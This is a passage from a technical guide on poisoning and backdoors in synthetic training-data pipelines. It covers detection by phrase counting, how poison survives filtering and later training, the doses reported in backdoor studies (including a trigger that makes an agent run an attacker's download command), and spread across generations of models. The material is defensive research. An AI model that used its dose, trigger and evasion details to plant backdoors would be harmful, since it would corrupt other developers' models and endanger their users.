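3. Have a second generator, ideally from a different developer, answer the same queries.
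4. Split each answer into overlapping runs of five words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. For each run, count the answers that contain it and the topics in which it appears. Count it only once per answer.
5. Sort the runs by number of topics and read the answers behind those that are much more common in the first generator than in the second.
6. Do the same for names of people, companies and products, and for unusual numbers. This catches some payloads whose wording varies.

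Runs of five words are a reasonable length because the shortest payload sentences in the experiments by Liang and colleagues had six. Shorter runs would include too many ordinary phrases. Some harmless phrases will still appear near the top, since many models often produce phrases like "it is important to remember". The second generator helps identify these, unless both generators were trained on the same poisoned data.

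Suppose Tindle mustard appears in 40 of the 2,000 answers, across 17 topics, and the second generator never mentions it. At that 2% infection rate, a random sample of 20 answers would contain no mention of the mustard about two times in three, but it would stand out in the sorted list.

The number of answers needed depends on the infection rate and on how many wordings the payload has. Liang and colleagues used three wordings for each subject. The table shows roughly how many answers give a 95% chance of finding a particular wording at least five times.

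| Infection rate | One wording | Three equally common wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 14.48% (lowest with the model-written shell) | 60 | 190 |
| 2% | 460 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 27,500 |

Checking 2,000 answers is enough to detect poison at almost all the infection rates that the Virus Infection Attack produced, except those with the payload at the start of the answer and the 0.22% for e at the end. That is too few answers to detect poison at the rates typical of ordinary poisoning. A developer who already has a large generated dataset can run the same count on that dataset instead, with little extra work.

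Clean queries don't include the seeds, so they can't reveal an instruction hidden in one. To find such an instruction, the auditor should run the count on samples generated from the real seeds, grouped by seed using the lineage record. If a phrase recurs mainly in samples from one seed, it should disappear when the auditor generates again without that seed. The auditor can also repeat the earlier marker test for measuring c with a harmless request in the seed, such as to use an invented word in every answer. If generated samples are fed back into the prompt, the auditor should add an instruction to copy the request into each sample, and run this test on a separate copy of the pipeline.

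The count will miss a payload that the generator paraphrases each time, unless the payload includes a distinctive name or number. It will also miss a backdoor that stays hidden until its trigger appears. A recurring phrase isn't proof of an attack, because the generator's developer may have trained it to add a disclaimer or promote a product. The auditor should look for the phrase in the generator's training data, if that data is available, before calling the phrase poison.

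## Following the poison through filtering and into the trained model

After generation, the developer usually removes duplicates, scores the remaining samples for quality, mixes in other data, trains the student model and then trains it further. Filters lower the number of poisoned samples, but mixing in other data only lowers their share of the training set. In experiments with simple backdoors, the number mattered far more than the share, so adding clean data is a weak defence. Researchers designed the poison used in those experiments, and it may take more samples for poison written by a generator to work.

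### The count and the share at each stage

Suppose a generator writes 52,000 samples, 1% of them infected. A filter then keeps 80% of the clean samples and 50% of the infected ones, and the developer adds ten times as much clean data. These rates are assumptions.

| Stage | Clean samples | Infected samples | Infected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation | 51,480 | 520 | 1.00% |
| After filtering | 41,184 | 260 | 0.63% |
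| After mixing | 455,624 | 260 | 0.057% |

The filter halves the number of infected samples but lowers their share of the data by only 37%, because it also discards clean samples. Mixing divides that share by 11 without changing their number. If the developer then trains for three epochs (passes through the data), the student is trained on infected samples 780 times.

For other rates, let r be the infected share before a filter, k the fraction of clean samples it keeps and p the fraction of infected samples it keeps. Then

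new share = rp / (rp + (1 − r)k).

When r is small, this is roughly r × p/k. The share therefore rises whenever the filter keeps infected samples more often than clean ones, even though the count falls.

The number of infected samples before filtering varies greatly with the attack. Liang and colleagues measured a median infection rate of 0.05% for ordinary poison. At that rate, 26 of the 52,000 samples would be infected, and 13 would remain after filtering. At 60%, a rate within the range of their Virus Infection Attack, 31,200 would be infected and 15,600 would remain.

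### Removing duplicates

How many infected samples a duplicate filter removes depends on how similar they are. If the 520 samples are 40 texts repeated 13 times with trivial changes, the filter might keep only 40. If they are 520 different answers that share one sentence, it might keep them all, as Self-Instruct's filter could.

An attacker can use their own generator to produce the necessary variety. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write poisoned documents using 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and 50 writing styles, which allows 500,000 combinations. They added the documents to FineWeb, an already filtered web corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have survived filtering.

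Removing duplicates can also increase the share of infected samples. Generators often produce repetitive output, so a filter might remove 40% of the clean samples and only 10% of the infected ones. In the example, this would leave 468 infected samples and raise their share from 1% to 1.5%.

### Quality scoring

Quality filters screen for text that is wrong, clumsy or surprising, but poisoned text, such as AutoPoison's fluent refusals, may be none of these. The web filters that Graf and colleagues tested also did little to single out poisoned pages.

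A filter can do better when the poisoned answers are wrong. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets of about 500 samples each. The datasets included 100 poisoned samples, which were negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled positive. The trained model labelled 92.8% of negative test texts about James Bond as positive.

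The filter ranked the training samples by their loss under a model trained for two epochs. Loss is high when a model predicts a sample's answer badly. Dropping the 6.3% of samples with the highest loss removed half of the poison. A model retrained on the rest made the planted error 35.2% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 3.0%. A filter that removed the same proportions from the 52,000 samples would leave 260 infected samples, or 0.53% of the remaining data.

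This kind of filter is very sensitive to how long the model has been fine-tuned. After six epochs the model had learned the poisoned samples too, and removing half of them would have meant dropping 53.2% of the data, slightly more than random dropping would require. With a model that had not been fine-tuned, removing half would have meant dropping 22.4%.

Poison written by the generator may be harder to catch by scoring. The generator probably assigned the payload a fairly high probability, so a score from the same model may not flag it. Scoring with another developer's model would be safer, although this is an inference that Wan and colleagues did not test.

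### Whether the count or the share matters

Earlier studies of pretraining generally assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest of these used over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

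The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained each configuration three times.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference. With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size. Training the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference.

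In the charts Anthropic published with the study, the attack's effect rises sharply once a model has seen between 100 and 250 poisoned documents. If other backdoors behave similarly, a filter that removes half of the poison could stop an attack with 300 samples and have almost no effect on one with 3,000.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Across datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples. In another, they trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to answer in German after a trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Ninety samples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

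They also fitted an equation to the German results, in which n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned samples:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b).

According to this equation, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 samples raises the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success by about 17%, from 32 to 37. Both numbers are lower than in the experiments, possibly because the published coefficients are rounded. The equation is therefore more useful for judging the effect of dataset size than for predicting how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

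The learning rate, which controls how strongly each sample changes the model, had a much larger effect. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed to exceed 80% from 20 to 90. The number also depends on when the poison appears in the student's training. With Llama, poison mixed evenly through the data worked best, while poison placed all at the start was mostly ineffective because training on the clean samples that followed weakened its effect.

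### Other measured doses

The figure of about 100 samples predates the 2025 study. Wan and colleagues tested both falsely labelled poison and correctly labelled poison, which a human reviewer would approve. With correctly labelled poison, 100 samples produced the planted error 55.6% of the time, 200 produced it 71.6% of the time and 400 produced it 77.6% of the time. Even 400 of these were less effective than 100 falsely labelled samples, so a sample count means little without a description of the poison.

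A trigger can be the length of the input rather than a word or phrase, as *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows. A language model receives each token's position as well as the token itself, so it can learn to behave differently when a text is long. With 90 poisoned samples, the paper's models gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 91.43% of inputs of the trigger length. One unpoisoned model already gave that label 25% of the time because the label was one of four news categories, so the backdoor doesn't account for the full 91.43%.

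The poisoned inputs are ordinary text, so a search for odd phrases won't find them. A pipeline that shortens or rewrites its samples might accidentally break a trigger based on text length, particularly if the trigger is one exact length. A trigger that covers every text above a certain length would be harder to break.

The table sets these results beside those of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoor had to survive much more training.

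| Study | Planted behaviour | Poisoned samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, false labels | Treat texts about James Bond as positive | 100 | 92.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, correct labels | Treat texts about James Bond as positive | 100 | 55.6% |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Write gibberish | 250 | Worked at all four model sizes |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | Answer in German | 50 to 90 | Passed 80% |
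| Wen and colleagues | Give a chosen label to inputs of a certain length | 90 | 91.43% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Run an attacker's command | 2,500 | 1.4% after all later training |
| Hu and colleagues, either trigger | Run an attacker's command | 250 | 0.0% after all later training |

Anthropic describes the 250-document backdoor as simple and low-stakes, and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The results of Hu and colleagues support that caution. The two studies differ in several ways, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

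### Why generated poison may need a larger dose

The 260 infected samples in the worked example exceed most of the fine-tuning doses in the table. They might still be too few, because a generator may reproduce an attack only in part.

In the backdoor experiments, every poisoned sample paired the trigger with the attacker's behaviour. A generator can produce one without the other, as in the picnic example. If all 260 samples mention Tindle mustard but only 60 are picnic recipes, the dose for the picnic backdoor is 60, and any picnic recipes without the mustard work against the backdoor.

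Samples that contradict the backdoor seem to matter much more than unrelated clean data. When Souly and colleagues enlarged their Llama datasets, they added harmless instructions, none of which showed the model refusing a request that contained the trigger. Wen and colleagues did add contradictory samples, texts of the trigger length with correct labels:

| Trigger | 20 contradictory samples | 50 | 100 |
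|---|---|---|---|
| One exact length | 96.88% | 96.68% | 78.12% |
| A range of lengths | 98.10% | 96.20% | 86.71% |
| Any length above a threshold | 97.96% | 96.43% | 94.90% |

A hundred contradictory samples noticeably weakened the exact-length trigger, while a hundredfold increase in unrelated data had little effect in the German experiment. The studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it implies that a developer who wants to dilute poison should add good answers on the subjects where poison is likely. Adding data indiscriminately is probably much less effective.

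Variety among the poisoned samples can help or hurt the attacker. Wan and colleagues also tried to make a model fail at any task when the input mentioned a certain phrase. They drew 756 poisoned samples from varying numbers of tasks. With two tasks, scores on new tasks fell by 10.6 points when the phrase appeared, hardly more than the 8.1 for an unpoisoned model. With 36 tasks, they fell by 42.9 to 46.0 points. A generator that spreads a payload over many subjects could therefore make it more effective.

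In that experiment the trigger stayed the same while the tasks around it changed. A generator might also vary the trigger or the payload, for example by turning a picnic into a barbecue or the brand name into "a good mustard". The student would then have fewer examples of any one association. It might still learn a looser association, but none of these experiments measured whether it does.

Poison without a trigger is another uncertain case, because ordinary text on the same subject competes with it. In the brand experiment by Graf and colleagues, increasing the amount of poison 100-fold less than doubled the shift in the model's preference. They changed the count and the share of poison together, so the result doesn't show which one caused the larger shift.

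A developer can measure the dose for a particular pipeline with the harmless marker from the earlier test:

1. Collect infected samples that the generator actually wrote. Hand-made ones would probably be too consistent.
2. Build training sets with 0, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 of them. Keep the other data the same, including any samples that contain the trigger without the marker.
3. Train a student on each set with the learning rate and number of epochs planned for the real run.
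4. Test each student on prompts with and without the trigger.
5. Repeat the training at least three times for the doses near which the marker first appears, since results there are likely to vary most.

Testing with a small student model takes less compute, but the results may not apply to a larger one. In experiments by Wan and colleagues, larger models were easier to poison when the attack aimed to make them output a positive label, and harder when it aimed to make them fail on any task.

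### What survives later training

Developers often train a student on synthetic data and then continue with other data. This can remove a backdoor, though the results vary widely.

Training on clean data was fairly effective at weakening backdoors in the study by Souly and colleagues. When they put the poison at the start of fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean samples. As a stand-in for safety training, they also trained models backdoored to answer in German on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such samples greatly weakened the backdoor, and for a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, 2,000 nearly eliminated it. But these samples specifically taught the models not to answer in German, and a developer who doesn't know the payload can't target it so precisely.

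Unrelated training was less effective at removing a backdoor in experiments by Wen and colleagues. They planted a length-triggered backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to classify news. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for an unpoisoned model, so an ordinary performance check would not have detected the backdoor.

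Hu and colleagues followed poison through more stages. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to work as an agent that writes terminal commands. They started with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then used preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and finished with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on tasks that a program can check.

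The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. One trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", and the other was a string of rare punctuation marks. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter models, averaged over three training runs. In every column except the last, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

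| Trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After GRPO | After GRPO, single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare punctuation | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figure of about 92% is accurate for an attacker who gets many chances. For a single request it is closer to half.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more visible. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model doesn't yet know the conversation format they test it in. An auditor who tests only before fine-tuning could therefore approve a model whose backdoor appears afterwards.

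The form of the poison also mattered. Most of the successful poison consisted of technical documents that stated the rule linking the trigger to the command. Example conversations were much less effective, with a final success rate of 3.2% for the file path. This seems to conflict with the Virus Infection Attack, in which written descriptions of a backdoor often worked less well than examples. The difference may come from the training stage, since Liang and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data, or from the far larger number of documents here. For developers who pretrain on rewritten web pages, a plain statement of the rule in a seed document could be more dangerous than an imitation chat.

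At lower doses, very little of the attack survived. With 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the corpus) and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model ended at 1.4%, or 0.07% of single attempts. With 50,000 documents it ended at 0.8%. More poison is very unlikely to have weakened the attack, so the difference is probably due to chance, as Hu and colleagues also conclude. Each figure comes from one training run.

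In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents ended at 20.8% for the rare trigger. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, or about 500,000 documents, averaged 4.0%. The first model's backdoor was stronger even though it had fewer poisoned documents and a smaller poisoned share. Neither the count nor the share explains that, so a developer shouldn't treat any dose from these experiments as a safe limit.

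The larger runs support the claim that bigger models keep the backdoor better. With 0.1% poison and the file-path trigger, the backdoor's final success rate was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. But the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, and even the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

These results also suggest how to test a student after later training. In one of the 4-billion-parameter runs, the rare trigger worked in 3.96% of single attempts and at least once in 32 attempts on 20.0% of prompts. If every prompt had been equally susceptible, it would have worked at least once on about 73% of them, so the successes were concentrated on certain prompts. An auditor limited to 3,200 attempts will probably learn more from trying 3,200 different prompts once each than from trying 100 prompts 32 times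 each.

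## Measuring spread across successive generations of models

A model trained on poisoned samples may later write training data for another model. The poison then grows or dies out depending on how strongly each model amplifies it and how much of the next training set that model writes. Only one published experiment seems to have followed deliberate poison through several generations of language models. Ordinary poison faded after the first generation, while the Virus Infection Attack, which hides the payload in answers about other subjects, still worked in the fifth. Each model there trained on its predecessor's output, so the result is a poor guide to pipelines that mix in other data.

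### A test over several generations

A developer can run such a test with the harmless marker from the earlier tests.

1. Build two training sets that differ only in the marker. One has it in a known share of samples, such as 2%, and the other doesn't have it at all.
2. Train a model on each set, starting from the same base model.
3. Have both models answer the same queries with the pipeline's usual settings, and record the infection rates.
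4. Test both models on separate prompts and record the attack success rates.
5. Filter the answers and mix in other data as the real pipeline would. Record the infected share of each new training set.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for about five generations.
7. Repeat the whole experiment at least five times, including the training of the first model.

Five generations, two lines and five repeats come to 50 trained models, so most developers will need to use a small model. They will also need many answers from each model, because even if none of 10,000 answers contains the marker, the true infection rate could be as high as 0.03%.

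The clean line shows what repeated training does without any poison. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind, tracking how evenly models recognise the occupations of men and women from short biographies. The gap between the sexes generally grew when models trained repeatedly on synthetic text, but stayed roughly between 11 and 13 in the comparison line, which was trained on human-written text.

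A developer who repeats only the later generations, without retraining the first model, could mistake a chance property of that model for a reliable effect. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait and trained them repeatedly on their own output. When they found a case in which the trait grew, they reran it with new random numbers. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained it.

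### When poison grows and when it dies out

Let r be the poisoned share of a model's training set and A the amplification factor, so that the model's infection rate is A × r. Let m be the share of the next training set that this model writes. If the rest of that set is clean, then

next poisoned share = m × A × r.

While the shares are small, each generation multiplies the poison by about mA, so the poison grows if mA is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

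Liang and colleagues' single-generation results give rough values for A. The table uses their results for a hostile remark about Donald Trump, which they planted in 2% of the training samples.

| Attack | Infection rate | A | Poison dies out if m is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question and answer | 0.20% | 0.1 | Any value |
| Virus Infection Attack with a model-written shell | 22.98% | 11.5 | 8.7% |
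| Virus Infection Attack after a four-word phrase | 85.64% | 43 | 2.3% |

If the shell version starts at 2% and each model writes 10% of the next training set, the poisoned share rises slowly over the next three generations, to 2.3%, 2.6% and 3.0%. If each model writes only 5%, the share falls to 1.15%, 0.66% and 0.38%. In both cases the poisoned share can't exceed m, the fraction of the training set that the model writes, because the rest of the data is clean.

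Filtering raises these limits, but not by much when most samples are infected. The filter in the previous section's example kept 50% of infected samples and 80% of clean ones. At the 2% dose, it would raise the shell version's limit from 8.7% to about 13%, but the four-word version's limit only from 2.3% to 2.5%.

Graf and colleagues measured that 65.3% of plain brand claims survived a rewrite. If a pipeline rewrote the same documents five times and each rewrite kept that share, about 12% of the claims would remain. The real figure could be higher, since the claims that survive one rewrite may be harder to remove.

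Poison may also keep arriving from outside, for example in newly crawled pages. If the rest of each training set has a poisoned share f, and mA is below 1, the total settles at

(1 − m) × f / (1 − mA).

With f at 0.01%, m at 5% and A at 11.5, this comes to about 0.022%. The loop more than doubles the incoming poison, even though any single batch of it would die out.

When calculating m, the developer should count every model that may carry the same poison, because two generators trained on the same contaminated dataset don't dilute each other's poison.

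### Why one value of A is not enough

Liang and colleagues' infection tables cover only one dose, 2%, and the amplification factor A may differ at other doses. It must fall at high doses because the infection rate cannot exceed 100%. For example, a model trained on a set that is 85.64% infected can have an A of at most 1.17.

A could also be lower at small doses. As an invented example, suppose a model trained on 2% poison has an infection rate of 72%, and one trained on 0.1% poison has a rate of 0.5%. The amplification factors are 36 and 5. If m is 10%, mA is 3.6 at the larger dose and 0.5 at the smaller one, so a large attack would spread and a small one would die out in the same pipeline. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250, which suggests that such thresholds are plausible.

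A more basic problem with using shares is that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their share in the backdoor experiments of the previous section. If infection depends on the number too, adding clean data lowers m without slowing the spread, because the next model still trains on as many infected samples. To slow the spread, the developer would have to take fewer samples from the previous model.

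The share of infected samples probably matters more for the Virus Infection Attack than for a backdoor with a rare trigger. The attack is meant to put the payload in answers to any query, so every clean answer in the training data is a counterexample. Unrelated clean data contains no such counterexamples for a rare trigger. This is an inference, which a developer could test by training one model on 100 infected samples and 5,000 clean ones, and another on the same 100 infected samples and 50,000 clean ones.

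Later models also differ from the first because they train on payloads that a generator placed, and these may be easier or harder to learn than the ones the attacker placed.

A developer can start with little compute by training separate models at several doses, such as 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The infection rate at each dose can be used to estimate the course of a longer chain. A full run over several generations then shows whether generated copies spread like the attacker's originals.

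### The five-generation experiment

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a series of models, each on synthetic data from the one before, and measured attack success over five generations. They report that the success rate of ordinary poisoning dropped significantly after the first model, while the rate for the Virus Infection Attack stayed stable and rose in some cases.

This is roughly what the simple model predicts with m at 100%. If each training set had 5,000 samples, ordinary poison with an A of 0.1 would fall from 100 infected samples to about 10, then to about one. When the expected number is one, there is a 37% chance that no infected samples remain and the payload disappears from the data. With the Virus Infection Attack, the second model would train on roughly 1,150 to 4,300 infected samples instead of 100, so it isn't surprising that the attack kept working.

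The evidence is one graph and a short paragraph. Neither the paragraph nor the caption gives the success rates, the payload or the number of runs. The caption describes one line for each kind of attack and none for a clean model, so the graph can't show how much of any change came from repeated training itself.

The experiment also measured only attack success. A developer who wants to know whether the poison will survive further mixing needs the infection rate.

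An m of 100% is about 11 times the limit for the shell version and 43 times the limit for the four-word version. The experiment therefore can't show whether the poison would survive if each model wrote 5% of the next training set.

It is also unclear whether each generation started from the original LLaMA-3 or from the previous fine-tuned model. If it started from the previous model, it could inherit the attack through its weights without seeing any infected samples. Ordinary poison declined quickly, which is some evidence that each generation started from the original, since poison in the weights would probably have faded more slowly.

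No experiment from 2026 appears to have repeated this test with a deliberate payload. The closest recent work follows traits and biases instead.

### Replacing or keeping the old data

Most research on training models repeatedly on their own output concerns model collapse, the loss of quality and variety over successive generations. Roe and colleagues summarise this work. Shumailov and others (2024) showed that collapse occurs, and Gerstgrasser and others (2024) found that keeping real data alongside the synthetic data can prevent it.

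Keeping old data helps against poison only if the old data is clean. Suppose the first training set is 2% poisoned, and the developer either replaces it every generation or keeps everything and adds an equal batch of new samples. With an A of 0.1, the poisoned share changes as follows.

| Method | First training set | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace all the data | 2% | 0.20% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
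| Keep everything and add a batch | 2% | 1.1% | 0.77% | 0.60% |

If a developer keeps the training data from every generation, all 100 of the attacker's original samples are still in the fourth training set. Ordinary poison that would otherwise have vanished within a few generations can then affect every later model. A developer should therefore check the first dataset with particular care before adopting this remedy for model collapse.

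If A is above 1, keeping the old data slows the growth but does not stop it. With an A of 11.5, the second training set would be 12.5% poisoned instead of 23%.

Model collapse might destroy some poison. If rare content disappears first as variety declines, a payload in 0.2% of samples is more likely to be lost than one in 80%. A payload's wording may also drift. In one example in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, successive generations of models increasingly changed the institutions and qualifications in a biography. A developer who counts only exact copies would miss a payload that changed in this way.

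### Biases that grow without an attacker

Biases that nobody planted can grow in these loops. According to Roe and colleagues, Ze Wang and others (2025) found that political bias increased as GPT-2 trained repeatedly on political documents it had written. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, the gap between men and women generally grew before scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped significantly, so a developer who watched only MMLU scores would have noticed the problem late.

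Whether a bias grows or shrinks across generations can depend on how the model generates text. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) derives an upper limit on how far a bias can grow and tests it on toxic language, among other things. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text overall, the models wrote less toxic text than their training data contained, so toxicity fell over time. A developer should use the same generation settings in every round of the test, because a change of settings could look like growth or decline in the poison.

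These results probably overstate the risk from an invented brand name. Each time the developer starts again from the base model, any bias in that model comes back, but the brand name can only come back through the data. Roe and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Ren and others (2024) in which repeated training amplifies the biases a model starts with. The same effect could strengthen a payload that agrees with an existing bias, though nobody seems to have tested this with deliberate poison.

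### Traits planted on purpose

Roe and colleagues' study is closer to an attack because they chose which traits to plant. They tested seven, including flattery, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious optimism they call "lucky" and a mystical tone they call "bliss". For each trait, they trained a first model on examples, had it write new data, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored each model for the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as growing if its score rose at least 15 points above the first model's in the fourth cycle or later.

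| Training data | Starting point of each model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | Original model | Traits mostly faded or held steady |
| Free-form documents | Original model | Traits grew in 12 of 270 trials |
| Free-form documents | Previous model | No growth in a test with one 4-billion-parameter model |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Original model | Traits mostly did not grow |
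| Preferred and rejected answers | Previous model | Traits grew over a wide range of settings |

In the experiments with ordinary answers, growth depended on tiny differences in the data. The "lucky" trait grew when the first model trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. When the first model trained on 26, the trait fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Chance has a large effect with training sets this small, and it may explain much of the growth. When each model trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the "bliss" trait stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles.

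Roe and colleagues show that a dominant behaviour can persist when m is 100%, but they don't test whether one that starts in 2% of the samples would spread. All of their starting examples showed the trait, so the poisoned share had no room to rise, and their results don't rule out growth from a small dose. They also chose open-ended questions that gave the trait a good chance to appear.

Roe and colleagues also argue that loss of coherence naturally limits how much a trait can grow. Some of their models ended up writing almost nothing but emojis, which would be hard to miss. This limit probably doesn't apply to a short payload, because an answer can contain one extra sentence about a brand and still be fluent. Even among the traits they studied, flattery grew in some runs while the answers still read smoothly.

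Preference training (DPO) was the main exception. Each cycle treated the previous model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, so training rewarded whatever made the previous model different from the original. If the original model is clean and the previous one mentions Tindle mustard, training rewards those mentions. A payload might therefore grow under this kind of training, although Roe and colleagues did not test one.

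In their paper's summary, they attribute growth to continual training, in which each model starts from the previous one. Their results suggest that continual training alone is not enough, since they found no growth when a model trained continually on its own documents. Growth was reliable only when they combined continual training with preferences. Starting each cycle from the original model mostly prevented growth. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the scores still rose, but only through the second cycle.

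### When attackers choose which samples survive

An attacker can also influence a loop by selecting samples instead of writing them. Many services show users several outputs and may train the next model on the ones they pick. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied the case where some of those users work for a competitor.

Their formula for a large number of options can be written as follows. Let φ be the share of malicious users, and let h and w be how often honest and malicious users pick a given kind of output, relative to random choice. From one generation to the next, the share of that output is multiplied by

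(1 − φ) × h + φ × w.

The same reasoning works with fewer options as long as the payload is rare. Suppose users see four answers, and the 5% of users who are malicious always pick one with the payload when there is one. They pick it four times as often as chance, so w is 4. If honest users don't care about the payload, h is 1 and the payload's share grows by a factor of 1.15. If honest users pick it 20% less often than chance, h is 0.8 and the factor is 0.96, so the payload slowly disappears. In a pipeline that also amplifies or dilutes the poison, this factor multiplies mA.

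Wei and Zhang tested their attacks on small image generators. They assumed that users preferred some classes of image to others, had each model produce 50,000 images, and trained the next model on the 25,000 that were selected. The attacks reversed 20% of the preference labels. After one round, the average user score was 6.36 out of 10 with honest choices and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so the attacks had roughly cancelled the effect of honest selection. Over further rounds, the attacked models came to produce mostly the least popular classes, with no noticeable drop in image quality.

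The attacker can use simple rules to choose which labels to reverse. In the paper's one-round comparison, these rules worked about as well as its gradient-based attack, although the paper calls them weaker. Reversing labels at random was much less reliable.

Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data does not defend against the attack. This is true for their goal of keeping the model close to what users prefer, because real data pulled the model back towards the original mix of images instead. That result would satisfy a developer trying to remove a planted payload, as long as the real data doesn't contain the payload.

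Their formula also shows that real data limits the damage. If everything else stays the same, the worst-case loss in user satisfaction is proportional to 1 / (1 − m), where m is the synthetic share of the training data. This factor is 10 when m is 90% and 2 when m is 50%. It is unknown whether language models behave the same way, since all the experiments used images or simple numerical data.

### Traits that pass on without visible samples

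A trait can still pass to the next model when the infection rate is zero. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from generated data that has no apparent connection to that trait. For example, a student can come to prefer owls after training on unrelated output from a model that prefers them. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this research covers a single round of training and calls for tests over several rounds.

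*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes a test of spread across successive generations of models. In chains where the trait reached the first student, it weakened slowly but was still present in later generations. This result is conditional because it excludes chains where the trait never reached the first student.

Changing the base model may break this kind of chain. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, subliminal learning does not occur when the generator and the student come from different base models. A student can still learn a visible payload from the text, whatever base model it started from.

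On-policy distillation, another training method, has no generator-written samples to check. The student writes its own answers, and a second model, the teacher, corrects it by showing the probability it assigns to each word. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports that students inherited backdoors from poisoned teachers this way. Attack success was above 90% when the backdoor made the model give a chosen label, and 69% to 77% when it changed the language style. These figures cover one step from teacher to student. To track such a backdoor through later generations, a developer would have to measure the attack success rate of each new student directly.

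## Screening seeds and samples, and removing what is found

A developer can look for poison before generation, in the generated samples, and in the finished student model. The table lists six defences, ordered from least to most work. The order is approximate, since counting repeated phrases takes less work than rewriting every response.

| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses | Published tests |
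|---|---|---|---|
| Review the seeds | Hidden instructions, false or odd answers | Seeds that look normal, a poisoned generator | One, on hidden instructions |
| Limit the use of each seed | One seed reaching much of the dataset | Many bad seeds, a poisoned generator | None found |
| Keep lineage records | Nothing alone, but they make removal possible | Poison that nobody notices | None found |
| Have another generator write the responses again | Payloads in the old responses | Payloads in the instructions, poison that both generators share | Indirect evidence only |
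| Screen the samples | Inserted sentences, repeated phrases | Concealed insertions, traits with no visible text | Several, with mixed results |
| Test the student | Behaviour that needs no trigger | Backdoors whose trigger the tester never tries | Several, weaker on backdoors |

### Reviewing seeds

At two minutes per seed, one person could read Self-Instruct's 175 seeds in about six hours. The 88,334 questions in *Self-Verified Distillation* would take about 2,900 hours, so for a collection that large, a model has to pick out the suspicious seeds for a person to read.

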